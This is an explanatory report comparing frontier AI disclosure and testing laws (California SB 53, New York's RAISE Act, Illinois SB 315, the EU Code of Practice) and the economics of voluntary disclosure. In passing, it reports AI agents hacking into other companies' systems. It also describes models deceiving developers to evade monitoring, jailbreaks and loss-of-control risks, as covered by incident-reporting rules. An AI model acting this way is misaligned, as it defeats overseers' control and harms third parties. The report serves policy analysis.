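# Mandatory Disclosure, Voluntary Testing and the Competitiveness Argument in AI Regulation

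## What disclosure and testing mean, and how the dispute arose

Frontier AI regulation is the set of laws, agreements and public promises through which governments try to limit the dangers of the most capable AI models. Lawmakers mostly worry about models that could help with biological or chemical weapons, carry out cyberattacks with little human direction, or escape their developers' control. They have mostly turned to two remedies, disclosure and testing. In disclosure, the developer tells the public or officials what a model can do and how the company handles the risks. In testing, someone outside the company examines the model. Either can be voluntary or required by law. Opponents of legal requirements say they slow the companies that obey them and give an advantage to rivals elsewhere, especially in China. People have argued about this since 2023, most loudly in the United States, where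 federal policy has changed direction more than once.

### The terms

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) treats frontier models as the most capable foundation models, a wider class of costly general-purpose systems that can power many different applications. Its examples from March 2025 included OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1, all of which newer models have since overtaken. A definition that changes as models improve is awkward for a statute, because a company needs to know whether the law applies to it, preferably before it spends money on training.

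Lawmakers have therefore used computing power as a stand-in. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), in AGORA's text, defines a frontier model as a foundation model whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (a one followed by 26 zeros). Later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count towards the total. President Biden's 2023 executive order used the same threshold. Computing power is a practical measure because a developer can estimate it in advance and an outsider can at least try to check it.

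The number is becoming a less reliable guide to capability, though. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, reported in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 operations. On the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, saw this as bad news for any scheme that relies on monitoring computing power. Another user replied that Kaplan's wording allows for the possibility that the company's very largest models used more. Even so, a statute with this threshold can miss models that its drafters clearly meant to cover. California's technology department must recommend each year whether to change the definition, and the first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027, according to the department's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*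 page.

The federal government has instead tried tracking capability directly, at least for cyberattacks. Under the White House's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), officials run classified tests of a model's hacking ability, and the director of the National Security Agency decides whether the model counts as a "covered frontier model". But nobody can look up the threshold. Juan Londoño of the libertarian-leaning Cato Institute complained to the Associated Press, in a story that Newsday (2026) carried, that the vagueness could let a government turn the policy against companies it is fighting with.

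A safety framework is a document in which a developer sets out which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. A developer publishes a transparency report with a particular model to cover its uses, limits, risk assessments and tests; companies usually call it a model card or system card. An incident report goes to a government after a model has caused, or come close to causing, serious harm. All three are forms of disclosure, in which the developer supplies the information and readers have to take much of it on trust.

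Testing means giving a model tasks to find out what it can do. Much of it is red-teaming, in which testers try to draw out dangerous behaviour. Biden's order listed some typical subjects, such as whether a model makes biological weapons easier to obtain, can find and exploit flaws in software, or could copy itself. Developers run such tests on their own models, but the dispute concerns tests by outsiders. In the United States, the main outside tester is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests frontier models by agreement with their developers.

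In a third-party audit, an independent organisation checks the developer's safety claims and practices as well as the model, sometimes by examining internal records and systems. Much of what an outside examiner learns can remain unpublished. For example, the evaluation group METR got extensive access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which judged how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could freely publish its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic kept the right to redact anything non-public. It redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the ground that it could help competing developers.

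Licensing bars a developer from releasing a model until a government approves it. A duty to test is not licensing, because a law can require the test and still let the company decide whether to release the model. The two are easily confused in debate, and the drafters of the June 2026 order evidently worried about this, because they added a clause denying that the order authorises any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

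### Two questions that the debate merges

What a developer has to hand over is a separate question from whether the law compels it, but Biden's order shows how easily the two are confused. The law firm Linklaters, in *New U.S. AI Executive Order Favors Tech Innovation While Prioritizing Security*, describes the order as having imposed "testing and reporting requirements". The clause printed in the Federal Register (2023) is narrower. It required companies to give the government the results of red-team tests. Until federal guidance on such tests appeared, this meant the results of any testing on the listed subjects "that the company has conducted". On that wording, the clause did not require testing, and a company that had done none had no results to report. The clause also gave officials no right to examine the model themselves.

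All four combinations exist in practice. Anthropic voluntarily published figures on how much of its research AI performs, how well it oversees its AI agents and how it allocates its computing power, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework. In May 2026, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let CAISI evaluate models before release, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026). Compulsory testing is the rarest combination. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine laws, bills and voluntary schemes by the Washington think tank CSIS, includes one approved US state bill with a firm duty to undergo third-party evaluation, Illinois's SB 315.

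| | The developer agrees | The law compels |
|---|---|---|
| **Information** | Anthropic's published measurements of its own AI research | California's SB 53: publish a safety framework |
| **Examination** | CAISI's pre-release tests of models from Google, Microsoft and xAI | Illinois's SB 315: undergo third-party evaluation |

A bill that requires testing can become one that requires only disclosure as legislators negotiate. Earlier drafts of both SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act required developers to bring in outside evaluators. Legislators removed that requirement from both, and developers now only have to disclose whether they used any. The change to SB 53 was one of many concessions to the bill's opponents, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 53* (2025).

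Testing is "voluntary" if no law requires it, but a company may still have strong reasons to agree to it. Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* reports that the administration calls its 2026 testing scheme voluntary but that the industry faces significant pressure to take part.

### From the 2023 commitments to the 2026 accord

The first American arrangement was a set of promises that seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made to the Biden White House in July 2023. They said they would have their models tested before release and share information about risks. In October, Biden used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that gives the president powers over industry, to require developers to report their test results. Some in the industry wanted to go further. According to CSIS, OpenAI was openly advocating licensing at the time.

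In May 2024 leading developers signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul, and CSIS counts 20 signatories. The European Union enacted its AI Act a month later. In California, Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 would have placed duties on developers, their computing providers and auditors, and it included a "kill switch" for shutting models down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024 (California Legislature, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, 2024). He then commissioned the report that Bommasani and colleagues wrote.

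President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and states passed their own laws in its place. Newsom signed SB 53, Wiener's much narrower second attempt, that September, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December. Both laws mainly require developers to publish their safety practices. The federal government tried to preempt state laws, that is, to replace them with a single federal rule or ban them. Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI legislation but dropped it, and in December Trump ordered a task force to challenge state laws in court.

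In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own, and let only a small group of partners use it. The Treasury secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve called in the heads of Wall Street firms to warn them about it. The administration had scrapped the federal reporting rules, but it briefly considered a government review of models before release. Trump called off a signing ceremony on 21 May over worries about the American lead in AI, and on 2 June he signed an order that invites developers to give the government early access to their models.

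On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary safety accord with Trump at the White House. This came after OpenAI and Anthropic reported that their AI agents had hacked into other companies' systems. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), the companies agreed to work with independent auditors. Trump called the pact "morally binding", while Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, called it self-regulation.

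### What each side argues

Companies are on both sides of this dispute. Anthropic, labour groups and AI safety groups supported SB 53, while the Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group opposed it and the California Chamber of Commerce asked for amendments. OpenAI has changed its position since it advocated licensing. In *A blueprint for a federal framework*, it argues that many of the building blocks for frontier safety already exist in the United States, citing the voluntary White House commitments and the partnerships with CAISI.

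The competitiveness argument is the claim that regulating AI developers slows them enough for less regulated rivals to overtake them, and that this loss outweighs the gain in safety. Its proponents would say that America leads in AI because its companies are inventive and, in the words of the June 2026 order, "because we refuse to stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". Trump's December 2025 order, the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), ties that leadership to national and economic security. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 describes a race for global dominance, and the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* identifies China as the main opponent the White House had in mind. On this argument, American rules do not slow Chinese developers, so every month an American company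 spends on compliance or waiting for an official review shortens its lead by a month, and different rules in each state make the delay worse. If America lost its lead, it would also lose much of its influence over how safe the most powerful models are. Trump summarized the argument in May 2026 when he refused to sign the first draft of the testing order, saying, "I don't want to do anything that's going to get in the way".

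Supporters of oversight argue that a developer knows far more about its model's dangers than anyone outside the company, has commercial reasons to release it quickly, and would suffer only part of the harm if the model helped somebody build a weapon. Bommasani and colleagues warn that some of the harms could be irreversible, and recommend a "trust but verify" approach that combines published information, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Supporters also argue that promises alone leave gaps. California's legislators wrote into SB 53 that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of them reported consistently or fully enough to protect the public. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of September 2026, about 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm. Some supporters also dispute that rules must make a country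 lose its lead, since a standard known in advance can spare companies harsher measures. They can point to June 2026, when the government put export controls on Anthropic's models after a dispute over jailbreaks, the tricks that get a model past its safeguards. A source familiar with the affair told Axios that an agreed way to rate how serious a jailbreak is might have made those controls unnecessary.

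## What disclosure laws require of developers

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's briefing *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). It was the first state law specifically about frontier AI. Governor Newsom described it as a blueprint for other states when he signed it, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, and New York and Illinois have since passed laws that copy much of its wording. An imaginary company can illustrate the law's duties. It earned $2 billion last year and is about to train a model using 3 × 10^26 operations.

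### A new model under SB 53

The law applies from the start of training. Under the enacted text, which AGORA reproduces, anyone who begins training a model meant to pass the 10^26 threshold is a "frontier developer", even if its release is months away.

The developer's duties then depend on its revenue. The company counts as a "large frontier developer" because it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. A start-up that trained an equally capable model with investors' money would have far fewer duties. It would have to publish some basic facts at release (such as the model's supported languages and intended uses), report serious incidents, make no materially false statements about catastrophic risk and not retaliate against whistleblowers. The civil penalties clause covers only large developers, so it is unclear what would happen under SB 53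 to a start-up that ignored the first three duties.

A large developer must publish a safety framework that covers ten subjects. These include the thresholds at which the company would treat a capability as dangerous, the safeguards it would then apply, its use of outside assessors, and how it protects unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. The company must describe how it "approaches" each subject, but the Act does not specify where thresholds should lie or how strong safeguards should be. Analysts for the California State Assembly called this a "very light-touch approach".

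The company must also "implement" and "comply with" whatever it publishes, which is the more demanding requirement. California's attorney general can now sue a developer for straying from its framework, which in 2025 would only have broken a voluntary promise. The company can still change the framework. It must review it at least once a year and publish any materially changed version within 30 days, with a justification, but the justification does not need anyone's approval.

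These requirements cover only catastrophic risk, which is defined narrowly. A single incident must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to destroy more than $1 billion of property. The model must also contribute in one of three ways: by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes harm that builds up slowly across thousands of separate users. It also excludes information that people could find in much the same form from a source other than an AI model.

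Suppose the company finishes training in spring and only its own engineers use the model until autumn. During that time it does not have to publish a transparency report, because it has not yet "deployed" the model, which in SB 53 means making it available to a third party. But every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the company chooses, it must send the Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency, a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use. As with the test results in Biden's order, this wording does not require the company to make an assessment. The framework has to explain how the company assesses these risks, but a company that committed to few assessments would have little to summarise. The public does not see the summaries, because the legislature exempted them from the state's public records law.

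The company must publish a transparency report by the time it releases the model in autumn. Besides the basic facts that the start-up would give, the report summarises the company's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps the company took to follow its framework. An ordinary system card is enough if it contains all this. There is no waiting period, so an official could first read the report on the day the model goes on sale.

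The company may redact what it must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe the kind of material it removed and explain why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. SB 53 sets out no regular process for inspecting that version.

If something goes wrong, the company has 15 days from discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the Office of Emergency Services. Where it finds an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. Four kinds of event count:

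- Someone steals, enters or alters the model's weights, and a person is hurt or killed as a result.
- The developer loses control of the model, and a person is hurt or killed.
- A catastrophic risk comes true and does harm.
- The model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

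This list is short enough that a company would not have to report the theft of its best model's weights if nobody was hurt. Developers probably would not have to report the 2026 episodes in which OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents hacked into other companies' systems either, unless the agents also deceived their developers in the way the last item describes.

Information about risks can also come from employees. SB 53 protects those whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Their employer may not punish them for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible manager about a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, or about a breach of the Act. It must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who files a report. If an employee sues and shows that reporting contributed to a dismissal,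 the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed the employee anyway, which is a hard standard to meet. Other employees have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

A large developer that fails to publish a required document, misleads the public about its risks, conceals an incident or does not follow its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Only the attorney general can sue to recover the penalty. For the imaginary company, $1 million is 0.05% of annual revenue, although one episode could involve several violations. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal body.

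### How New York, Illinois and the EU differ

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act began as a tougher bill than SB 53 but ended up close to it. Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois's governor, JB Pritzker, signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. The law firm Wilson Sonsini reports that most of it also takes effect in January 2027. The law's framework and audit duties follow a year later.

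The EU's AI Act imposes broadly worded duties on developers, and the Code of Practice details one way to meet them. Signing the Code is optional, and developers may show compliance by other means, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU Code, safety chapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Training compute** | More than 10^26 operations | Same | Same | 10^25 operations, or designation by the EU's AI Office |
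| **Revenue for full duties** | More than $500 million | Same | Same | No threshold |
| **Risks covered** | Weapons, autonomous cyberattack or crime, loss of control | Same | Same | Also large-scale manipulation and risks to fundamental rights |
| **Deadline for incident reports** | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm |
| **Deadline if life is in imminent danger** | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours | No separate tier |
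| **Who receives the reports** | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general | AI Office |
| **Maximum fine** | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaching the AI Act |

New York's main addition is a regulator with some discretion. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the text that became the final RAISE Act, lets the new office write rules and require developers to report or publish more than the Act lists. Large developers pay the office's running costs. They must also file a statement naming their main owners and a contact person, and they may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless that statement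 is current. This is closer to registering a company than to licensing, since the office has no power to reject a model. The first version of the bill had a whistleblower section, and CSIS calls its removal from the final Act a missed opportunity.

Illinois kept the whistleblower rules and added an annual audit. In the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, an independent auditor gets access to the unredacted documents and reports on whether the developer has substantially complied with its framework and disclosure duties. The developer must then publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days. The auditor examines the company's compliance and internal controls, and does not have to test the model. (CSIS's comparison gives Illinois a 15-day deadline for incident reports, but the enacted text has 72 hours.)

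Europe's rules cover more models than the American laws. As of May 2026, according to CSIS, the research group Epoch AI tracked three models trained with more than 10^26 operations (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5) and about fifteen more between 10^25 and 10^26. On those estimates, the American laws would apply to the models of two companies, xAI and OpenAI, while the heaviest European duties would apply to all eighteen or so. The AI Office can also designate a smaller model that it considers dangerous, whereas California's legislature would have to change the definition to cover one.

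The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) also goes further into how developers make decisions. Signatories must define risk levels, say which they consider acceptable and why, and estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest level they have reached so far. Before release, they carry out a full assessment. If the risk is unacceptable, they add safeguards and assess it again. Unlike SB 53, the Code also requires them to record, at least once a year, any failures to follow their own framework and the reasons for them.

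European officials see more, and sooner. A signatory must settle its framework at least two weeks before release, then give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days. It must also send the office a report on the model before putting it on the market, as the Dutch organisation ALLAI describes in its *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025). After an incident, the first report is due within two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for harm to health, rights, property or the environment. Developers must then send updates every four weeks until they resolve the problem, and a final report within 60 days after that, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). In the three American states, a developer may amend its first report if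 it learns more, but no law requires this.

The fines also differ greatly in size. Article 101 of the AI Act sets the European maximum, which is €300 million for a developer with a turnover of €10 billion. Since August 2026 the Commission has also been able to demand information, get access to a model and order a recall.

### From publication to safer conduct

California's legislators expected published documents to prevent accidents indirectly, through the people who read them. In the findings that open SB 53, they wrote that transparency can advance "accountability, competition, and public trust", and they admitted that "collective safety will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care". They did not explain how transparency leads to due care, but the steps are easy to infer. The developer has to produce the information, someone competent has to read it, and that reader has to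 be able to do something the developer would rather avoid. The developer also has to anticipate this and act more carefully beforehand.

Suppose the imaginary company's tests show that its new model gives real help to someone trying to make a biological weapon, and that users can get past the safeguards fairly easily. The company's own employees read these results first. A safety team that wants another month to fix the safeguards can point out that the company will publish a summary of the results on its website, and that a misleading summary would be illegal. If managers release the model anyway and describe the safeguards as strong, the safety team will be the only readers who know both what the report claims and what the tests found. The whistleblower rules exist so that a member of that team can tell the attorney general.

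State officials face two difficulties in enforcing SB 53. Reading assessments of AI models is a new task for the Office of Emergency Services, a disaster agency, and the Act does not specify what expertise its staff need. The office also has limited power. It can pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but the Act gives it no authority to delay a release or order a better safeguard. The attorney general can sue, and a court would then compare the company's conduct with its framework. That comparison works well if the framework contains a definite commitment, such as never releasing a model above a certain threshold without a particular safeguard, but badly if the company promised only to take appropriate measures. Under SB 53, the court could not rule that the framework itself was too weak.

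Customers and insurers can put more direct pressure on a developer because they can take their money elsewhere. A bank choosing between two models might prefer the one whose developer reported fewer problems or better outside testing. An insurer could charge more, or ask for the unredacted assessment before offering cover. Both need to be able to compare developers, but SB 53 falls somewhat short of its own aims here. The legislature declared that "standardized, and objective reporting" was necessary but let each developer choose its own thresholds and methods, so one company may rate a risk "high" that another would rate "medium".

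Journalists and outside researchers can compare this year's framework with last year's and ask why a commitment is missing. They have no formal power, but customers, insurers and legislators are more likely to learn of a problem from a news story than from a long system card.

The last step is the least certain, because a developer that expects all these readers can protect itself either by making the model safer or by putting vaguer promises and fewer assessments in its documents. SB 53 gives it some reason to do the latter, since a company that publishes a strict framework and slips once has broken the law, while one that promised very little has not. The ban on misleading statements does not prevent this, because a vague promise can be honest. Europe's Code limits it somewhat by requiring frameworks to be "state-of-the-art" and to contain certain decisions, although "state-of-the-art"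 is open to interpretation.

### "Trust but verify"

Newsom's veto of SB 1047 partly explains why a legislature that took catastrophic risk seriously left so much to the companies. In his veto message, quoted in an analysis for the California State Assembly, he insisted that the state must adopt safety protocols and that bad actors should face severe consequences. But he refused to "settle for a solution that is not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis", meaning evidence about where the technology was heading. Bommasani and colleagues therefore drew on empirical research, historical case studies and modelling for their June 2025 report, which proposed the "trust but verify" approach.

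In November 2026 the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, published *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a guide to putting that approach into practice. The guide starts from what it calls an evidence dilemma. AI changes so fast that a government that acts early may lock in rules that do not work, while one that waits may leave people exposed to serious harm. The guide proposes a law whose first purpose is to produce evidence. Because companies have most of the technical expertise, the state trusts them to design their own safety practices and to disclose the evidence behind them. Government bodies then verify the companies' claims, and lawmakers use what they learn to write better rules later.

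An obvious objection to SB 53 is that it relies much more on trust than on verification. The legislature dropped outside evaluators and did not replace them with inspections, so nobody is responsible for regularly checking whether a developer follows its framework. The attorney general can act on a breach only after learning of it, most likely from an employee, a journalist or the company itself. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues write that the approach "empowers government bodies to verify industry claims", but that description is generous, because the agency receives summaries and the attorney general depends on tips. But they also think California still has to strengthen its system for evaluating models, make sure the government hears enough about serious incidents, and prepare for the possibility that AI takes over AI research completely.

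Defenders of SB 53 can reply that lawmakers should use early rules to gather evidence before they prescribe anything. If a legislature had required a specific test for dangerous capabilities in 2023, developers might still be running it on models that it no longer fits. This is a good reason to leave the choice of thresholds and safeguards open, but a much weaker reason not to check whether companies do what they said they would. Such a check would not fix any particular safety practice in law, and it would add to the evidence that the approach depends on. Illinois's audit duty is an attempt at such a check, and developers there still write their own frameworks.

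The reply also depends on evidence becoming available. California's Office of Emergency Services must produce annual summaries of incidents, without companies' names, from 1 January 2027. New York's summaries begin in 2028 and Illinois's by January 2029. Because most reportable events involve death, injury or an actual catastrophe, the first summary could well be nearly empty. Readers would then have trouble telling whether the models had been safe or the definition of a reportable incident had excluded most of the problems.

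## Whether developers disclose and keep promises without a legal duty

California's legislators passed SB 53 partly because they found voluntary disclosure too inconsistent. An argument in economics implies that such a law should be unnecessary. If a company can prove how good its product is, and customers treat silence as a bad sign, every company except the worst has a reason to publish. Economists call this unravelling. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom made the argument in separate papers in 1981, and *Certification Design with Common Values* also credits earlier work by Viscusi and by Grossman and Hart.

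### Why silence should unravel

Suppose five firms sell AI models whose safety an expert would grade from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), with one firm at each grade. Each firm knows its own grade and can prove it for free. Buyers know there is one firm at each grade, but not which firm has which grade, and they pay a price equal to the grade they expect.

If all five firms keep quiet, buyers expect the average grade and pay each firm 3. The firms with grades 5 and 4 can earn more by publishing their grades, so they do. Buyers now know that the three silent firms have grades 1, 2 and 3, and they pay each of them 2, so the grade 3 firm publishes too. Buyers then pay the remaining two firms 1.5 each, and the grade 2 firm publishes. Only the grade 1 firm is still silent, and it gains nothing from silence because buyers can work out its grade, so a disclosure law would give them no new information.

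The result changes if publishing costs something. Suppose quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1, buyers again pay the quality they expect, and publishing costs a firm *c*. Let *t* be the quality at which a firm earns the same whether it publishes or stays silent. Every firm below *t* stays silent, so buyers expect silent firms to have an average quality of *t*/2 and pay that much. A firm at *t* earns *t* − *c* if it publishes, so *t* − *c* = *t*/2, which gives *t* = 2*c*.

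If publishing costs 0.2, all firms of quality below 0.4 stay silent and sell at 0.2. A firm of quality 0.35 would have only 0.15 left after publishing, so it prefers to stay silent, even though buyers then underrate it. A firm of quality 0.5 would have 0.3 left, so it publishes. At a cost of 0.4, four in five firms would stay silent, and at 0.5 or above no firm would have a reason to publish. The cost could come from paperwork, a lawsuit that quotes the company's own risk report, or a hint that helps a competitor.

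This version of the theory doesn't by itself support a law, though. Quality is fixed in the model, so disclosure only moves money from worse firms to better ones. Forcing the firms below 0.4 to publish would cost each of them 0.2 and make no product safer. The case for a law depends on informed buyers choosing differently, or on firms improving their products because they know people will look.

### Which assumptions fail for AI

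The argument needs several things to be true at once:

- Outsiders can check what a firm publishes. This is partly true of AI. Researchers can rerun a test on a released model if the developer supplies the code and prompts, but they can't check a claim about the company's internal security.
- Publishing is cheap. Developers say it isn't, and they have a point about some kinds of information, such as the details of how they train their models.
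- Buyers know that the firm knows its own quality. *Certification Design with Common Values* cites a 1985 result by Dye: if some firms are uninformed, bad firms can hide among them. Suppose disclosure is free but half of all firms have never measured their quality. With quality again spread evenly from 0 to 1, informed firms below about 0.41 stay silent, because buyers can't tell them from the firms that have nothing to report. An AI developer can likewise say truthfully that it has not run a particular test.
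- Buyers notice silence and pay less because of it. A bank's purchasing department might. Most people who use a chatbot have probably never opened a system card.
- Publishing doesn't make competition fiercer. The economists V. Joseph Hotz and Mo Xiao showed that even a firm with a good product may keep quiet when disclosure is free, because informed buyers can become more sensitive to price, which lowers profits. It is unclear how much this matters in AI.
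- Buyers care about the quality in question. This is the most serious failure for catastrophic risk. If a model helps somebody make a biological weapon, most of the victims will not be the developer's customers. A customer who wants help with a spreadsheet gains very little from the safeguard that would have prevented it, and may find it a nuisance.

*Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010), a review focused on health care, education and finance, concluded that unravelling often does not happen in practice, even though buyers in those markets are the ones at risk. For AI, the theory suggests that developers will publish what helps them sell and withhold what matters mainly to people other than their customers.

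### What developers publish when nobody makes them

The best test of voluntary disclosure is an annual scorecard run by researchers at Stanford and other universities. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Thirty-four cover what goes into a model (such as data, computing power and labour), 30 cover the model itself, including its risks, and 36 cover its use after release. Two researchers scored each item separately, and the companies could then contest the results or publish more. The scoring took place before SB 53 took effect, and the researchers judged that Europe's Code of Practice had come too late to influence the results, so the scores mostly reflect what companies chose to do. No 2026 edition seems to have appeared by early December 2026, although a journal published the 2025 paper that year.

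The average score was 40.69, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney each scored 14. The best-known American developers were in the middle, with Anthropic at 46, Google at 41 and OpenAI at 35.

Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) announced the results, and its headline is probably right about the direction. But the 17-point fall is a poor measure of how much companies changed, because the researchers kept only nine indicators unchanged. They wrote 55 new ones and derived the other 36 from old ones, often making them stricter. For example, a company used to earn a point for vaguely describing what its model could do, and now it has to list the capabilities it deliberately trained for.

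The set of companies changed too. Alibaba, DeepSeek, xAI and Midjourney were new in 2025 and averaged about 22. The paper gives enough figures to work out both years' scores for eight companies, and their average fell from about 53 to about 47. That is a third of the headline drop, and even this smaller fall reflects changes in the indicators as well as in conduct. Individual scores moved sharply in both directions. Meta fell from 60 to 31 and the French developer Mistral from 55 to 18, while IBM rose from 64.

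The scores also depend on how the researchers gathered information. In 2024, all 14 companies wrote their own reports for the index. In 2025, only seven of the 23 companies the researchers approached agreed to do so, and the researchers compiled reports for six others from public documents. Companies that wrote their own reports scored about twice as high as the others, partly because they could reveal information outsiders would not have found.

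Still, some companies did withdraw information. OpenAI named its computing provider in 2024 but not in 2025. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, stopped disclosing the size of its training data, and Meta released no technical report for Llama 4. These examples are better evidence of a decline than the average is, because they compare the same company on the same question.

The pattern across topics fits the theory well. Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of what their models could do, but only four (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) tested for risks before release and published the results when the model came out. Three published evidence that their safeguards worked. Wan and colleagues suggest that this is because good capability results attract customers, while risk results could help people who sue the company. Even the published tests are hard to check. Two companies released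 the code and prompts needed to repeat their capability tests, only IBM did so for its risk tests, and none adequately reported how much the test questions overlapped with the training data.

A developer's customers also seem to affect how much it discloses. The three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses. As a group, the four business-focused companies scored more than twice as high as those that serve both businesses and consumers. A company that builds a product on someone else's model takes on some of the model's risks, so it has reason to ask the developer questions. Unravelling should work roughly this way, but it worked best among companies that are not at the frontier. IBM put the full cost of one of its Granite 3 models at $10 million, a tiny sum by frontier standards. The companies with the most powerful models had less to gain from openness and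 probably more to lose.

Companies gave reasons for their silence. Anthropic answered 27 of the 100 items by stating that the information was proprietary. Google argued that figures on computing power, combined with other details, could reveal its methods to competitors and help attackers. Some of this is plausible, and in the theory's terms it amounts to a high *c*, but it does not explain all of the silence. Eight of the 13 companies described how they protect their model weights from theft, even though secrecy has an obvious justification there, and Wan and colleagues thought that this level of detail compromised security little or not at all.

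A low score on the index is not evidence that a model is dangerous. Many indicators, such as those on water use and organisation charts, have little to do with catastrophic risk, and each counts as much as the indicator on risk tests. A company could publish everything and still be careless, or publish little and be careful.

### Whether companies kept their promises to the White House

A developer that publishes little might still keep its promises. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined the commitments that companies made to the Biden administration. Eight more companies joined the original seven in September 2023, and Apple followed in July 2024. The researchers used the White House's wording to split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, then looked in material the companies had published by the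 end of 2024 for evidence of each.

The average company satisfied 53% of the indicators. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they tested for all the risks the commitments listed, and only those two could show that they shared non-public information with the government. The first seven signatories averaged 69%, while those that joined in September averaged 45%.

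The companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, with an average of 17% in the paper's abstract and 22.9% in its main text. The figures differ because the abstract counts Palantir, a data-analysis company, among 11 companies that scored zero, while the results table gives it full marks. Either way, at least ten of the 16 companies had published nothing that satisfied the researchers.

A zero on weight security can mean that a company broke its promise to protect its weights, or that it protected them and said nothing. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required a company to publish anything, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that companies may have met commitments without leaving public evidence. The transparency index suggests that this did happen. Wan and colleagues found that results on weight security had improved a year later, partly because their questions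 led some companies to describe their measures for the first time.

The scores can also overstate how well companies kept their promises. The highest average, 92%, was for labelling AI-generated sound and images, but many companies earned those points automatically because they made no models of that kind. Other promises were so vague that almost any effort would count. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with child-protection groups, even though the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. A high score also can't show that the promise caused the conduct, since OpenAI and Anthropic might have tested their models just as thoroughly if they had never signed.

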